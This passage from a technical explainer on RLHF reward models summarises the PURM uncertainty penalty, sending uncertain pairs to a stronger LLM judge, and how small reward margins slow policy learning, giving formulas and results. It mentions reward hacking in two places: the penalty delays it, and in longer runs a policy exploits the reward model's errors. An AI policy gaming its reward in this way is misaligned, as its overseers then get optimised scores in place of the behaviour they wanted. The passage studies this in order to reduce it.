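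Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, use a penalty that mixes the two. Their model, PURM, outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each answer. To predict a vote, it averages the Bradley-Terry probability over both answers' distributions. An answer's uncertainty is the average overlap between its distribution and those of many other answers. If two answers have means that are $d$ apart and standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, and $V$ is the sum of their variances, the overlap is

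$$e^{-d^2/(4V)}\,\sqrt{2\sigma_A\sigma_B/V}$$

which is 1 if the distributions are identical and near 0 if they are far apart.

When the team swapped the winner and loser in a growing fraction of the training pairs, PURM's uncertainty rose until the fraction reached one half and then fell. It was also higher on mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text than on ordinary English chat. An answer may therefore lose reward either because it is unfamiliar or because the labels on similar answers conflict, and $u$ alone does not show which.

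They then trained a policy with 3 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini judged its answers against GPT-4o's. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's win rate peaked at 49.1% after 640 steps and then declined. With PURM and a penalty weight of $\lambda = 10$, it peaked at 54.7% after 960 steps. Ensembles of five ordinary reward models reached between 47.0% and 50.3%. Without the penalty, PURM did about as well as the ordinary model, and with $\lambda = 50$ the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

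The penalty clearly delayed reward hacking in this experiment, but it treats an answer as certain if its mean score is far above all the others, because its score distribution then overlaps little with theirs. If every answer has a standard deviation of 1, the overlap between two answers' distributions falls from 1 to 0.14 as the gap between their means grows from 0 to 4. With $\lambda = 10$, an answer that scored 4 points above all the rest would avoid most of the penalty, even if the reward model had overrated it. The experiment also used a single model as the judge, so it couldn't show whether the penalty made answers worse for a minority of readers.

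### Asking a stronger judge

A developer can send uncertain answers to a second model instead of penalizing them. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, combine a fast model that compares two answers with DeepSeek-R1, a slower language model that reasons before it gives a verdict. They measure the two kinds of uncertainty separately. The fast model's predicted preference estimates how evenly people would split, and a second number shows how far the pair lies from the training data. Only pairs with a high second number go to DeepSeek-R1. Xu and colleagues reason that a judge may add little on pairs where human preferences are inherently split.

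The formula for the second number also fits the theory of how much information a vote provides. Each training pair reduces the uncertainty about similar pairs in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that one answer wins, so evenly split pairs reduce it most. Training on many pairs like the road trip would therefore leave the model confident that similar pairs are close, and it would not call a judge to confirm this.

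The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks when the team sent different fractions of the pairs to the judge.

| Benchmark | Pairs sent | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | none | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 43% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | none | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 27% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

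The gains were smaller when the team used the combination to train a chatbot. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 29.8% when the judge decided the most uncertain 18% of pairs, and 28.5% when it decided a similar number of randomly chosen pairs.

The experiment compares this rule only with random selection. Selecting the pairs with the smallest margins would have tested whether a judge is wasted on split pairs. Both benchmarks record a single correct answer per pair, so they cannot show how the method handles disagreement between people. It may handle close splits badly, because when the judge picks a winner, the method treats the verdict as almost certain and assigns a large margin, even if people would split 55 to 45. It assigns a margin of zero only when the judge's verdict is "tie".

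### How small margins slow learning

A reward model that gives contested pairs small margins also gives the policy less to learn from. In a choice between two answers, let $q$ be the policy's probability of giving A, and suppose it starts at one half. The slope of the training objective with respect to the policy's log odds is

$$q(1-q)\left(m - b\ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right)$$

At the start this equals $m/4$, so the policy changes 27 times as fast on a pair with a 75% vote share as on one with a 51% share.

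Razin and colleagues generalize this to policies with many possible answers. They measure reward variance, the variance of the scores among the answers the policy gives to a prompt. For two equally likely answers whose scores differ by $m$, it is $m^2/4$. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a set amount is at least proportional to the average variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. The result holds however accurately the reward model ranks the answers.

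To test this, they treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true preferences and trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. One of the reward models they compared ranked every answer perfectly but had artificially small gaps between its scores. The policy improved more slowly with it than with less accurate models that separated the answers more. Across the six reward models, the improvement in true reward after one pass over the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. In the first few passes, an imperfect model worked better than the true scores. In longer runs this advantage can reverse, because the policy exploits the imperfect model's errors.

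No people voted in this experiment, so its small gaps do not represent contested pairs. Slow learning is appropriate if people are evenly split, because there is little reason to move the policy toward either answer. Shrinking all scores equally is not a problem, since a team can scale them back up.

Slow learning does harm in a divided population because it can affect preferences that all readers share. In the earlier example of the clumsy sentence, the correction was worth 0.5 to every reader, but the fitted margin was only 0.09. A policy trained on that margin would at first learn to avoid clumsy sentences less than a fifth as fast as it should.

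One response to small margins is to train only on clear pairs. Geometric averaging comes close to this, since it ignores even splits and gives little weight to pairs near them, and it improved win rates in its experiments. But those pairs were hard for PaLM 2, and nobody checked whether people disagreed about them. The team also ran the opposite test, removing every pair of plans for which PaLM 2 gave one plan a probability of 80% or more. This cut the training set from about 60,000 pairs to 30,000. The policy trained with geometric averaging still beat GPT-4's plans 72% of the time, so it did not need the clearest pairs.
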